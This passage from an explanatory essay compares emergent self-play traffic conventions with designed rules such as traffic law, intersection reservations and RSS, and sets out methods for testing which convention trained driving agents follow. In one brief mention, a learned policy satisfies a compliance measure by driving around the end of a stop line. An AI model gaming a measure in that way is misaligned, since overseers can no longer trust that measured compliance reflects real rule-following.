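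An increase in videos could come from larger fleets rather than worse coordination between the cars. If two fleets on the same streets both double in size, their cars will meet about four times as often. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Texas passed 1,000 registered vehicles in late October 2026, so meetings between fleets are probably becoming more common.

### A robotaxi hits a delivery robot

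On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right at an intersection in the Los Angeles area hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes the robot as crossing the street and trying to get onto the sidewalk. The Waymo braked hard but still struck it at 4 mph. Neither machine was damaged, and both continued after a short pause. AI Incident Database's *Incident 881* places the collision in West Hollywood and adds that the robot had reportedly moved into the turning lane.

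The collision is better evidence that a priority convention depends on recognising the other party as a road user than that two learned conventions clashed. Waymo's software had classified the robot as an inanimate object. A car can brake for an object, but it has no basis for predicting that the object will yield or keep moving across its path. The robot was also under remote human supervision, which is Serve's normal practice at intersections, so a person may have influenced when it crossed.

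OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary, links delivery robots from Serve and Coco Robotics to blocked sidewalks and to injuries, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. It doesn't establish who should have yielded. The complaints about blocked sidewalks point to a limit of the "robot yields" rule, because a robot that stops to yield may still be in the way.

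### What companies disclose about training

The reports on the Austin standoffs describe what the cars did but not how Waymo, Zoox or Tesla trained them. The Waymo's inching and the Cybercab's reversing could have come from self-play, imitation of human drivers or hand-written code, and it is hard to tell which from behavior on the street.

A police lieutenant in Austin told The Austin Chronicle that automated vehicles were complying more with traffic signals than with officers directing traffic. This looks like the result of a designed rule about signals, but a system trained on human driving or rewarded for obeying lights might do the same. The newspaper also cites a letter in which the local school district counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles had passed stopped school buses. An observer who tried to infer the company's rules from those 19 cases alone would probably have got them wrong.

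PlusAI, which develops automated driving for heavy trucks, states in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that cooperative behaviour "emerges on its own" when its simulated drivers train together. The company's examples include yielding to let another vehicle merge and waiting for a clearer gap. PlusAI says that it never hard-codes politeness and that these behaviours appear because they keep everyone safer.

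This is the company's own account, and it includes no counts of who yielded and no test of whether a different passing order could have emerged. It is consistent with how the Gigaflow and Tartu policies behaved, but like those results, it is evidence of yielding rather than of a particular convention. PlusAI also puts its simulated drivers under strict constraints against intentional collisions and leaving the road, but does not explain how these constraints affect the reward.

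The claim concerns the simulated drivers, not trucks on public roads. PlusAI uses these drivers to create difficult situations, for instance by instructing 60% of them to change lanes at the same time. Its driving system, SuperDrive, learns from the resulting scenes and from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. On the road, SuperDrive proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other problems before the truck follows one. If a truck slows for a merging car, the cause could therefore be self-play, the human driving it learned from, or the safety layer.

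## How emergent conventions differ from designed rules

An emergent convention and a designed rule can produce the same behaviour, but the difference between them matters when a newcomer arrives, traffic changes or two machines collide. The three main designed alternatives at a crossing are traffic law, reservations from a computer at the intersection, and a mathematical model of careful driving.

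### How designed rules settle a crossing

Where no road has priority, traffic law usually determines who goes first by a cue that drivers can see. At a four-way stop, the first driver to arrive goes first. In much of continental Europe, drivers at an unsigned crossroads yield to traffic from the right. These rules are easy to memorise but don't cover every encounter. Three cars at a German T-intersection can each owe priority to another. When a car meets a delivery robot, priority depends on whether the robot is legally a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else.

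Under reservation-based control, vehicles book their passage through an intersection instead of relying on a visible cue. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which a computer, the intersection manager, divides the intersection into a grid of tiles. An approaching vehicle radios its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can brake and accelerate. The manager simulates the vehicle's path and checks whether another vehicle has already reserved any of the same tiles for the same moments, with a margin for error. If the tiles are free, the manager reserves them. Otherwise the vehicle must slow down and send another request, and it may not enter without a reservation.

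The basic policy, "first come, first served", ranks vehicles by when they request passage rather than when they arrive. Dresner and Stone therefore limit how often distant vehicles can send requests. After a rejection, a vehicle due to arrive in $s$ seconds must wait $\min(0.5,\ s/2)$ seconds before the manager considers another request, so a vehicle already at the line can send requests almost continuously. In simulations with three lanes in each direction, the average delay rose to only about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. A version that made every vehicle stop first, like a stop sign, added about 3 seconds even in light traffic. The main drawback is the cost of the infrastructure. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) acknowledged this in *Replacing the Stop Sign* and turned to intersections without a manager.

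Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets each vehicle drive as it likes until a crash becomes possible, and then limits what it may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the company Mobileye. They based it on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

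$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case. The front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If both cars travel at 10 m/s, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 and 8 m/s², the gap must be 14.1 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, it would have to be 20.4 metres.

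RSS relies on signs, lights or the type of road to determine which road has priority at a crossing. If the car's road has priority, the robot must be able to stop before reaching it, unless the robot is far enough ahead that the car has room to brake. If neither road has priority and the two arrive together, RSS requires both to brake but doesn't determine which moves off first. It can therefore prevent the crash in the crossing game but not the standoff. Researchers continue to build on RSS, for instance in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

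### Six differences

| | Traffic law | Reservations | RSS | Emergent convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can people read the rule? | Statutes and signs | The manager's program | Published formulas | Nowhere; it is in the network's weights |
| What does it depend on? | Road users knowing and obeying it | Radio contact with the manager | Assumed braking and response times | Reward, traffic density and partners in training |
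| What happens in an unfamiliar situation? | General duties fill some gaps | Vehicles without a reservation stay out | Vehicles brake if the distance is unsafe | The network still selects an action, which may not fit the convention |
| How can outsiders learn it? | By reading | By following the protocol | By reading | By watching or by trial |
| Who waits? | Whoever the law names | Whoever asks later | Whoever lacks priority | Whoever training happened to disfavour |
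| Who answers for a breach? | Whoever broke the law | Whoever left the reserved path or time | Whoever failed to respond properly | Nobody, unless another rule applies |

Suppose two cars reach a four-way stop and the slower one arrives a second earlier. The law gives the slower car priority, and anyone can look this up. A trained policy may instead have learned to send the faster car first, which matched arrival order in nearly every test because faster cars tend to arrive first. Someone has to test the policy in a case where speed and arrival order favor different cars, because reading the network's weights would not reveal which rule it learned.

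Suppose that roadworks divert a main road's traffic onto a side street for a month. A yield sign on the side street would still apply. Agents that kept learning might give priority to the side street instead, as Mashayekhi and colleagues' simulated cars did when the balance of traffic changed. Agents with a fixed policy would keep the convention that suited the traffic they trained on. Fixed policies are more likely on public roads because robotaxi companies update their software in releases. An emergent convention there would not adapt to the diversion until the next release at the earliest.

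Designed rules can also fail in unfamiliar situations, especially when two of them conflict. Drivers in the United States must generally remain stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo had also designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo reported that an August 2025 update had changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). After the update, some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

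The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the update. Waymo could identify the two rules and change which one took precedence, whereas developers of a purely learned policy would have to retrain it and check that nothing else had changed. But regulators are investigating whether Waymo's fix failed, because most of the violations in their inquiry came after the company said it had deployed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

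A robot maker entering a new city could join a reservation system by following its protocol, without knowing how the system grants reservations or how other companies' vehicles work, but a person on foot or in an older car could not. Dresner and Stone note that human drivers would be stuck indefinitely at an intersection that ran on reservations alone and kept every light red. Their mixed version gives people ordinary green lights and lets automated vehicles through on red if they hold a reservation. An emergent convention needs no equipment, but newcomers have to learn it from examples or by trial and error, which can lead to near misses on the road.

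Dresner and Stone required that every vehicle eventually cross, even if stranding one would be better for all the others. Self-play has no such requirement unless someone adds it, and in simulation, efficient policies have left drivers on quiet approaches waiting for minutes. Designed rules can also be unfair. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines a system that auctions reservations, so that drivers who value their time more get preference. If the bids are in money, a care worker who can't afford to bid much may wait at every junction on the way home. A city can see this in the auction's rules before it installs the system, but it can find out who loses under an emergent convention only by measuring who waits.

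RSS assigns responsibility from positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who steps onto a zebra crossing against a red light. With the values above, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs about 20 metres to be sure of stopping. If the car is farther away than that, it must brake, because right of way is "given, not taken". If it is closer and hits the pedestrian, it is not responsible. An emergent convention has no such test. When cars from two companies have learned different priority orders and collide, each has behaved as trained. A court would have to judge them by traffic law or the duty of care, as would anyone assigning blame for the Austin standoffs.

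### What counts in favour of each

The main reason to let conventions emerge is that road users meet in more ways than anyone can list. Gigaflow's agents resolved gridlocks and turned around at accidents without a script for either. With hand-written software, someone has to foresee such cases or fix the failures afterwards. In July 2026, for example, Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zones or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). The recall doesn't show that self-play would have done better, because Waymo's cars may have learned some of this behaviour, and agents trained in a simulator without construction zones would learn nothing about them.

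Conventions that emerge in a simulator adapt to its conditions, which may differ from those on the street. Even in the simulator, the fit can be poor, because an inefficient convention such as "slower first" can be stable. Both points weaken the case supporters can make that emergent conventions fit local conditions.

Designed rules tend to be more predictable than emergent conventions, but writing a rule down doesn't ensure that drivers follow it. Drivers at the unsigned Belgian crossroads often broke the priority rule. The stronger advantage of a precise written rule is that people can prove things about it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that cars on a multi-lane road will not collide if all of them respond as RSS requires, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal proofs for cars travelling in the same or opposite directions. However, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022)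 explains that the safety proof assumes the other vehicles also act responsibly. The guarantee also fails if the car in front brakes harder than the formula allows for.

Without a proof, developers depend on testing, which finds rare failures slowly. A system that causes one fatal crash per million hours has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a rate a thousand times lower would take 30 billion miles of driving, and that the testing would have to start over whenever the software changed. Their employer, Mobileye, had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. Having to repeat the tests is a particular problem for emergent conventions, because retraining a policy can unintentionally change who yields.

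### When the fastest go first

Giving faster road users priority can save time overall, but it makes the slowest wait, and they are often the ones a crash would hurt most. Many crosswalk laws instead require drivers to yield to pedestrians.

Under priority by speed, waiting times rise steeply for slow walkers. Suppose that cars pass a crossing at random at an average rate of $q$ per second, and that a pedestrian needs a gap of $g$ seconds. The average wait is

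$$\frac{e^{qg}-1}{q} - g.$$

On a two-way street with 1,080 cars an hour, $q$ is 0.3 cars per second. Someone who crosses in 5 seconds waits 6.6 seconds on average. Someone who walks half as fast needs 10 seconds to cross and waits about 54 seconds, about eight times as long.

Letting the cars go first isn't even efficient when the pedestrian is the slower walker. If a pedestrian blocks a lane for $r$ seconds, the drivers in it lose about $kr^2/(2(1-k/m))$ seconds in total, where $k$ is the rate at which cars arrive and $m$ the rate at which a queue clears. If traffic is equal in both directions, cars leave a queue 2 seconds apart, and restarting adds 2.5 seconds to the blockage, then stopping for the faster walker delays drivers by about 12 seconds in total, and stopping for the slower one delays them by about 34. Priority by speed therefore reduces the combined delay of drivers and pedestrian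 by around 5 seconds with the faster walker but increases it by around 20 with the slower one. The earlier comparison of one car and one robot didn't show this because it left out the rest of the traffic.

Self-play would not necessarily find the better order, especially if drivers' rewards depend only on their own trips. Basing rewards on everyone's total wait would help, but it would still count a second of a frail person's wait the same as a second of a driver's. The reward might also treat a crash as equally bad for both, as it does in Pal and colleagues' simulator. Developers can choose differently, as SHRED does by doubling the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

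Written rules can also assign priority differently from place to place. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority on a typical residential street but give cars priority on roads where people normally keep to the sidewalk. Agents might discover a workable order for each street by themselves, but people have to decide how much each party's time and safety should count.

### Combining learned and written rules

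Designers can combine the two approaches by rewarding agents for legal behaviour, but agents will still break a rule if obeying it would reduce their reward by more than the penalty. Gigaflow used short red lights in training for this reason. Agents may also satisfy the measure of compliance without following the rule, as the Tartu policy did when it drove around the end of the stop line.

Developers can instead put hard limits around a learned policy. RSS suits this use because it doesn't depend on how a vehicle chooses its actions. If the policy proposes to accelerate into a crossing, the safety check calculates the highest acceleration that RSS allows with respect to each nearby road user and applies the lowest value. Within the limits, the policy can still learn who goes first.

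Limits of this kind also affect what other agents learn. If a car always brakes for anyone who enters its path more than 20 metres ahead, others have an incentive to enter at 21 metres. For much the same reason, Tang's policy became very aggressive among drivers that always yielded. Including the limits in training would reveal this problem before the cars reached the road. But the learning cars may then rely on the limits, as Wang and colleagues' robot vehicles may have relied on the rule that settled their ties.

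A third option is to let agents learn a rule and then write it down. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Neural Traffic Rules*, partly did this by attaching the learned rule to places instead of drivers. They divided a floor into square blocks and trained a network to calculate numbers for each block that adjust the speed and direction of any agent passing through. The network learned either by imitating a known traffic rule or from a reward for clearing congestion. It calculates the numbers once, before the agents set off, and the agents need only basic collision avoidance. The method coordinated up to 240 agents.

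A new robot could immediately follow such a rule by looking up the block it is in. A person could not, because the numbers can't be interpreted without the network. To make the rule public, someone would have to express it in words or a formula and check that agents following that version behave the same way. This is easier when the convention is simple. At the Belgian crossroads, for example, the town could put up yield signs that confirm the priority drivers already tend to give the busier road.

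### When priority rests on authority

A police officer directing traffic can overrule lights, signs and conventions. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond at intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The car probably stopped, lost sight of the officer and drove on, although neither account gives the full sequence. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

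The car could not have determined from speed, arrival order or side of approach that it should stay where it was, because all three can be the same with or without an officer. The gesture isn't enough either. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. The car has to recognise the officer's role from a uniform or the surroundings. It must also retain the instruction, which still applies when a van drives between them. Gigaflow's policy could not retain it, because it receives only the current scene.

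A similar problem arose on a California freeway on 6 November, the day Waymo completed the update. The highway patrol was holding traffic behind its cars while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards a gap near the patrol cars until officers closed it. The gap was off limits only because the police had closed the road. Judged by movement alone, the line of stopped cars was an obstacle to drive around.

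It is unclear from the reports on the recall whether the fault was in a learned or a hand-written part of the software, so they are not evidence that either approach is worse. They do show that a system needs some way to establish who has authority. Dresner and Stone faced this problem with ambulances. When an emergency vehicle approaches, their intersection manager grants reservations only to vehicles in that vehicle's lane, including those in front of it. Since any vehicle could claim to be an ambulance, they suggested a secret key to prevent abuse, but an officer's hand signal can't include one.

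Self-play could teach agents to treat a raised hand like a red light if the simulator included officers and crossing traffic moved when they signalled. But agents would not learn who is entitled to give the signal unless the designers also included people without that authority and reduced the agents' reward for obeying them.

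## How to check what convention a trained population follows

Several different conventions can produce the same smooth traffic. To find out which one a trained population follows, a tester can work through five steps:

1. State the suspected convention as a condition that each encounter either meets or breaks.
2. Build encounters in which the suspected cue favours one road user and rival cues favour the other.
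3. Change the cue, keep everything else the same, and see whether the order of passing changes.
4. Pair agents from separate training runs.
5. Search for encounters in which the convention fails.

### Turning a hunch into a testable condition

"Faster road users have priority" is too vague to fail a test. A more precise version would be that when two road users are on a collision course and neither has reacted yet, the one moving faster at that moment enters the conflict point first in at least 95% of encounters. Speed is compared before either reacts because a road user that has decided to yield may already have slowed down, as with the drivers in Kunming.

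Two agents are on a collision course when they would overlap at the conflict point if both held their speed. Pairs that would miss each other keep their order without any convention, so Pal and colleagues' first-come measure is hard to interpret.

Whether a road user yielded is harder to measure than which one passed first. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* judged each stop-line encounter by eye because it had no general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle had yielded. This took so much effort that it examined only one of its two policies. In a simulator, a tester could instead run each encounter with both road users and then once with each of them alone. If a car reaches the conflict point after 4 seconds alone but 5.5 seconds with a robot present, and the robot's time doesn't change, the car yielded. If both take longer, they hesitated or got stuck.

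### Separating speed from arrival time

Suppose a tester releases a car at 10 m/s and a delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, each 20 metres from the crossing. The car arrives after 2 seconds and the robot after about 13. The car goes first, but it would under almost any convention.

If the car starts 40 metres away and the robot 6 metres away, both arrive after 4 seconds, so arrival order can't settle who goes first. Moving the car's starting point then changes who arrives first without changing either speed, which helps separate a convention based on speed from one based on arrival order. In the table, the robot always starts 6 metres away and arrives after 4 seconds.

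| Car starts at | Car arrives after | "Faster first" predicts | "Earlier first" predicts | "Nearer first" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 m | 3.7 s | Car | Car | Robot |
| 40 m | 4.0 s | Car | Either | Robot |
| 50 m | 5.0 s | Car | Robot | Robot |

With the dimensions used earlier, the car takes half a second to clear the robot's path and the robot takes 1.8 seconds to clear the car's. They are therefore on a collision course whenever the car starts between about 35 and 58 metres away. The car can still stop from any of these distances, since braking at 2 m/s² takes 25 metres.

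If the car goes first in all three rows, arrival order is not the deciding cue, but "cars first" and "larger first" fit the result as well as "faster first" does. Testing a car that starts 4 metres away and moves at 1 m/s would separate "faster first" from the other two, because the car would still arrive after 4 seconds but the robot would be faster.

If the robot goes first in all three rows, "slower first" and "nearer first" both fit. Tied arrivals cannot distinguish these rules, because distance is speed multiplied by time, so the slower party always starts nearer. The rules can be distinguished using two cars with similar speeds and slightly different arrival times. For example, if car A approaches at 10 m/s from 40 metres and car B at 9.5 m/s from 41 metres, A is nearer but B is slower, and they arrive 0.3 seconds apart, close enough to collide.

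### A model of who goes first

With more than a few cues, a statistical model is easier to interpret than a table. Logistic regression estimates how much each cue changes the odds of going first. For road users $i$ and $j$, let

$$P(i \text{ goes first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_v (v_i - v_j) + \beta_t (t_j - t_i) + \beta_s (s_i - s_j) + \beta_r r.$$

Here $v$ is speed, $t$ is the time each would arrive if it held its speed, and $s$ is length. The variable $r$ is 1 if $i$ approaches from $j$'s right, −1 if from the left, and 0 if they meet head-on. If $i$ is always the car, $\beta_0$ measures any tendency for cars to go first that the other cues don't explain.

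Suppose the fitted values are 0.4 for speed (per m/s) and 2.5 for arrival (per second), with the rest near zero. When the car and the robot would arrive together, the speed difference of 8.5 m/s gives $z = 3.4$, and the car goes first 97% of the time. This falls to 71% if the robot would arrive one second before the car, and to 50% if it would arrive about 1.4 seconds before. Speed strongly influences who goes first in this population, but the faster party does not have absolute priority.

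In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) fitted a model of this kind to human drivers. Nine pairs of people controlled only their acceleration as two lanes merged into one. The experimenters told them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and explained that neither driver had the right of way. Each pair drove each of 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times. Of the 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision.

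The position variable was projected headway, or how many metres ahead one car would be at the merge point if both held their speed. Each metre of headway raised $z$ by 1.15, while each extra metre per second of speed lowered it by 3.41. When both cars were due to arrive together and one was 0.8 m/s faster, the faster driver went first about 6% of the time, ignoring a small left-right bias.

Siebinga and colleagues explain this result by noting that the faster driver was usually farther back when the drivers gained control of their cars. "Nearer first" fits the result as well as "slower first" does, for the reason given above. In Yang and colleagues' crossing game, a speed advantage helped players go first, but it also brought them to the conflict point earlier. The two experiments do not contradict each other, and they show that a tester who leaves out a variable can easily get the sign of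 the speed effect wrong.

A trained policy that always takes its most likely action may produce the same order every time, in which case the fitted coefficients grow without limit. It is simpler then to move the car's starting point one metre at a time and record where the order switches. The tester should also fit a separate model to each training run. If half the runs learned "faster first" and the other half "slower first", a model fitted to all of them would put the effect of speed near zero, even though speed decided the order in every encounter.

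### Changing a cue: the stop lines in Tartu

Speed can correlate with priority even if the agents don't respond to it. To check whether they do, a tester can use a simulator to change only the speed that the networks receive as input. Changing a vehicle's actual speed would also change its arrival time and stopping distance. Both agents' networks need the same false values, because otherwise they may disagree about which agent is faster and both go.

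Such an intervention can produce combinations that never occurred in training, so a strange result may come from the unfamiliar combination rather than from a convention. Removing a feature that is often absent anyway avoids much of this problem. The Tartu researchers did roughly this with stop lines.

The researchers built 63 encounters at intersections and roundabouts on their map of the city. In each, one vehicle approached on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The vehicles started from positions where they would collide if both kept a constant speed. The researchers ran all 63 encounters, then ran them again with the stop lines hidden from the policy.

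The first set of runs had no collisions. The main-road vehicle yielded in 59% of encounters and the side-road vehicle in 41%, so the population did not follow the legal rule. Hiding the stop lines changed only one outcome. In that encounter, the side-road vehicle went first when the line was visible and yielded when it was hidden, which is the opposite of a stop line's intended effect.

The main-road vehicle yielded in 37 of 63 encounters (59%). If each encounter had an even chance of going either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time ($p \approx 0.2$). The 95% confidence interval for the main-road vehicle's yielding rate runs from about 46% to 71%, so the result is compatible with both no preference between the two roads and a moderate tendency for main-road vehicles to yield.

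The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true collision rate is $c$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no collisions in 63 encounters is $(1-c)^{63}$. This chance stays above 5% until $c$ reaches about 4.6%, so a population that crashed in one of every 22 such encounters could have passed the test.

Repeating the encounters is more informative. If the outcome had been random each time, with a 59% chance of the main-road vehicle yielding, only about 32 of the 63 outcomes would have matched in the second set of runs, but 62 did. An even split overall therefore doesn't mean that the order was random. Something other than the stop line, present in both sets of runs, settled nearly every encounter.

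The constant-speed set-up ruled out large differences in arrival time, so the likely explanation is other cues, namely speed, distance, side of approach, vehicle size and the shape of the junction. However, if the policy always took its most probable action, it would act the same way whenever it received the same observations, even if it followed no simple rule. Swapping the two vehicles' starting speeds, or mirroring the junction, would show whether one cue explains most of the 63 outcomes.

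The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of the stop lines. With one change in 63 encounters, the true share in which the lines matter could be as high as 8.5%. The experiment also tested only one trained policy, and a policy from another training run might use the lines. Pal and colleagues' vehicles learned to use a traffic light even though the reward didn't depend on its values, and vehicles could learn to use a stop line in the same way.

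### Pairing separate training runs

The tests so far describe one population. To learn whether another population would have settled on the same convention, a tester trains several and arranges the results of pairing them in a cross-play matrix. *ConventionPlay* defines its entries as

$$X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j),$$

where $J$ is the expected joint return when policy $\pi_i$ meets policy $\pi_j$. For the crossing, row $i$ can give the run that the car's policy came from and column $j$ the run that the robot's policy came from. This invented example shows the share of contested encounters that end without a crash or a standoff.

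| | Robot from A | Robot from B | Robot from C | Robot from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car from A** | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| **Car from B** | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Car from C** | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| **Car from D** | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The diagonal pairs each run with itself, and the high values there mean that every run learned a workable convention. The off-diagonal entries show which runs are compatible. A and B work well together and both fail with C, so A and B probably share a convention and C follows another.

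Run D works with everyone, as an adaptive policy would. *ConventionPlay* allows for such policies by letting its groups of compatible policies overlap.

The matrix shows that A and C are incompatible but not which convention each follows, so it helps to record the type of failure. If cars from A crash into robots from C, while cars from C and robots from A stand still, then A's convention favours the car and C's favours the robot. The encounters with different speeds and arrival times can then show which cue each run uses.

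If only a few training runs are compared, their agreement is weak evidence that training always produces the same convention. If each run had an even chance of settling on either order, five runs would all agree about 6% of the time and ten runs about 0.2% of the time. Even ten runs can easily miss a rare convention, since one that emerges in a tenth of runs would be absent from all ten about 35% of the time.

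*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports cross-play matrices for driving. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate human driving in one city, then adapted it to another by self-play on the second city's map. They did this for three pairs of cities, with five random seeds each, and tested all 25 pairings of seeds at 48 stages of training. The average success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point. At one stage of the transfer from Boston to Singapore, for example, both were 88.5%.

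The researchers conclude that their policies do not rely on fragile conventions specific to one seed. They attribute this to every run starting from the same imitation of human drivers and being penalised for moving far from it. The five runs were therefore very unlikely to develop different conventions, and their agreement is weak evidence of what self-play would produce without human data.

An average over ordinary trips can also hide a clash between conventions. If only one trip in a hundred depends on a contested crossing, pairing two runs with opposite conventions would lower the success rate by at most one percentage point, which is about as large as the variation the researchers saw between pairings. Computing the matrix from contested encounters alone would make such a clash obvious.

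### Searching for exceptions

A rule that holds in a few hundred similar encounters may fail in others. Chen and colleagues' agents kept right when two of equal size and speed met head-on but passed on the left when their sizes and speeds differed. Likely exceptions include encounters at nearly equal speeds, at blind corners, in roundabouts and between three road users.

Software can also search for exceptions to a proposed rule. A genetic algorithm starts with random encounters, keeps those that come closest to breaking the rule, then combines and alters them to make new ones. If the rule is that the faster party goes first, each encounter's score could be the number of seconds by which the faster party enters before the slower one, so a negative score would indicate an exception.

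*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a way to choose which encounters to run. The method works for agents that share one reward and estimate the future reward of each possible action. If one agent's best estimate for a starting state is 100 and another's is 20, at least one estimate is wrong. The method runs only the tests where the gap exceeds a threshold. Checking a state takes one calculation per agent and no simulation.

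The method exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm alone in most of the configurations tested, across four benchmark environments, none of which was a driving simulator. It checks only the starting state, so it misses disagreements that develop later. It also counts any unusually low reward as a failure, even when the agents' choices were compatible.

The method can also miss a conflict between priority conventions, because it only detects disagreement about how well an encounter will go. Suppose a car trained under "faster first" meets a robot trained under "slower first", and both were trained to maximise the total reward in the original crossing game. Each expects to go first while the other yields, so each estimates a total of 3. Their estimates match, so the method finds no disagreement, yet they crash. The method also doesn't suit most self-play drivers, which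 have separate rewards and learn through a different type of algorithm.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

A rule in ordinary language leaves room for argument about what counts as a breach. Temporal logic removes much of it by adding a few operators to ordinary logic, such as **G** ("always"), **F** ("at some point from now on") and **U** ("until"). Priority by speed becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{conflict} \land \text{faster}_i) \rightarrow (\lnot \text{in}_j \ \mathbf{U}\ \text{in}_i)\big).$$

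In words, whenever $i$ and $j$ are on a collision course and $i$ was faster at the start, $j$ stays out of the conflict point until $i$ is in it. The usual "until" requires $i$ to enter eventually, so a standoff breaks the rule, whereas a weaker "until" would let both wait forever.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German rules for intersections with lights, with signs and with neither into temporal logic, and evaluated them on recorded traffic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys this and related work. Translating laws by hand is slow, and newer systems use language models to do much of the translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports capturing the necessary timing relations in 83.9% of the Virginia law sections it evaluated.

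A precise formula can still be wrong. One of *NeuroSTAR*'s examples formalizes the duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle. In simplified form, it requires that if an emergency vehicle is approaching and no officer directs otherwise, the driver must at some point be stopped at the edge of the road and must stay there until the vehicle has passed. Because "at some point" sets no deadline, a driver who blocked an ambulance for a minute and stopped at the roadside after it had gone would satisfy the formula as printed. Someone would have to notice this gap before adding a time limit to close it.

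Whether a vehicle complies with a rule can also depend on a prediction of its path. In an example from *MakSafe* (2026), a car travelling at 5 m/s is about to enter one of two lanes. The vehicle ahead in the left lane is also travelling at 5 m/s, while the one in the right lane is travelling at 2 m/s. The rule requires any collision to be more than 2 seconds away. The car complies if it is assumed to take the left lane and breaks the rule if it is assumed to take the right. A test of priority has the same problem, because whether two vehicles are on a collision course depends on where each will turn.

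### Monitoring vehicles as they drive

A run-time monitor checks such rules while a vehicle is moving. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, built one that uses a language model to find the traffic laws that apply to a scene and turn them into requirements. They installed it in cars at a national competition in China. There, 20 automated driving systems from research institutions drove 15 scenarios on real roads with virtual traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, pedestrians at crosswalks and oncoming traffic at intersections without lights. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

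The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat other road users as physical objects and do not represent who has legal priority. If so, the systems must decide who goes first in some other way, and a monitor that checks only for legal violations cannot show how. A tester could instead have the monitor check several candidate conventions and see which one the vehicles break least often.

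Monitors do not need access to the policy, so they are useful to outsiders. However, they record only the encounters that happen. If faster cars always reach a junction earlier, monitoring that junction cannot show whether priority depends on speed or arrival order.

### Extracting a readable rule

Another approach replaces the neural network with a decision tree, which people can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the other vehicle less than 10 metres away?", that ends in an action. The tester records what the network does in many situations and trains the tree to make the same choices. The tree's fidelity is the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network.

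The choice of questions strongly affects how many a tree needs. An ordinary tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number. It can check whether the other vehicle is faster than 5 m/s, but not whether it is faster than the vehicle being studied, so it needs many questions to approximate "faster first". If the tester supplies the difference in speed as an input, one question is enough. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses "oblique" trees, whose questions can combine several quantities, and then merges neighbouring branches to get fewer rules. Such a tree can compare two speeds directly, but to compare arrival order, the tester would still have to supply the arrival times, because calculating them involves dividing distance by speed.

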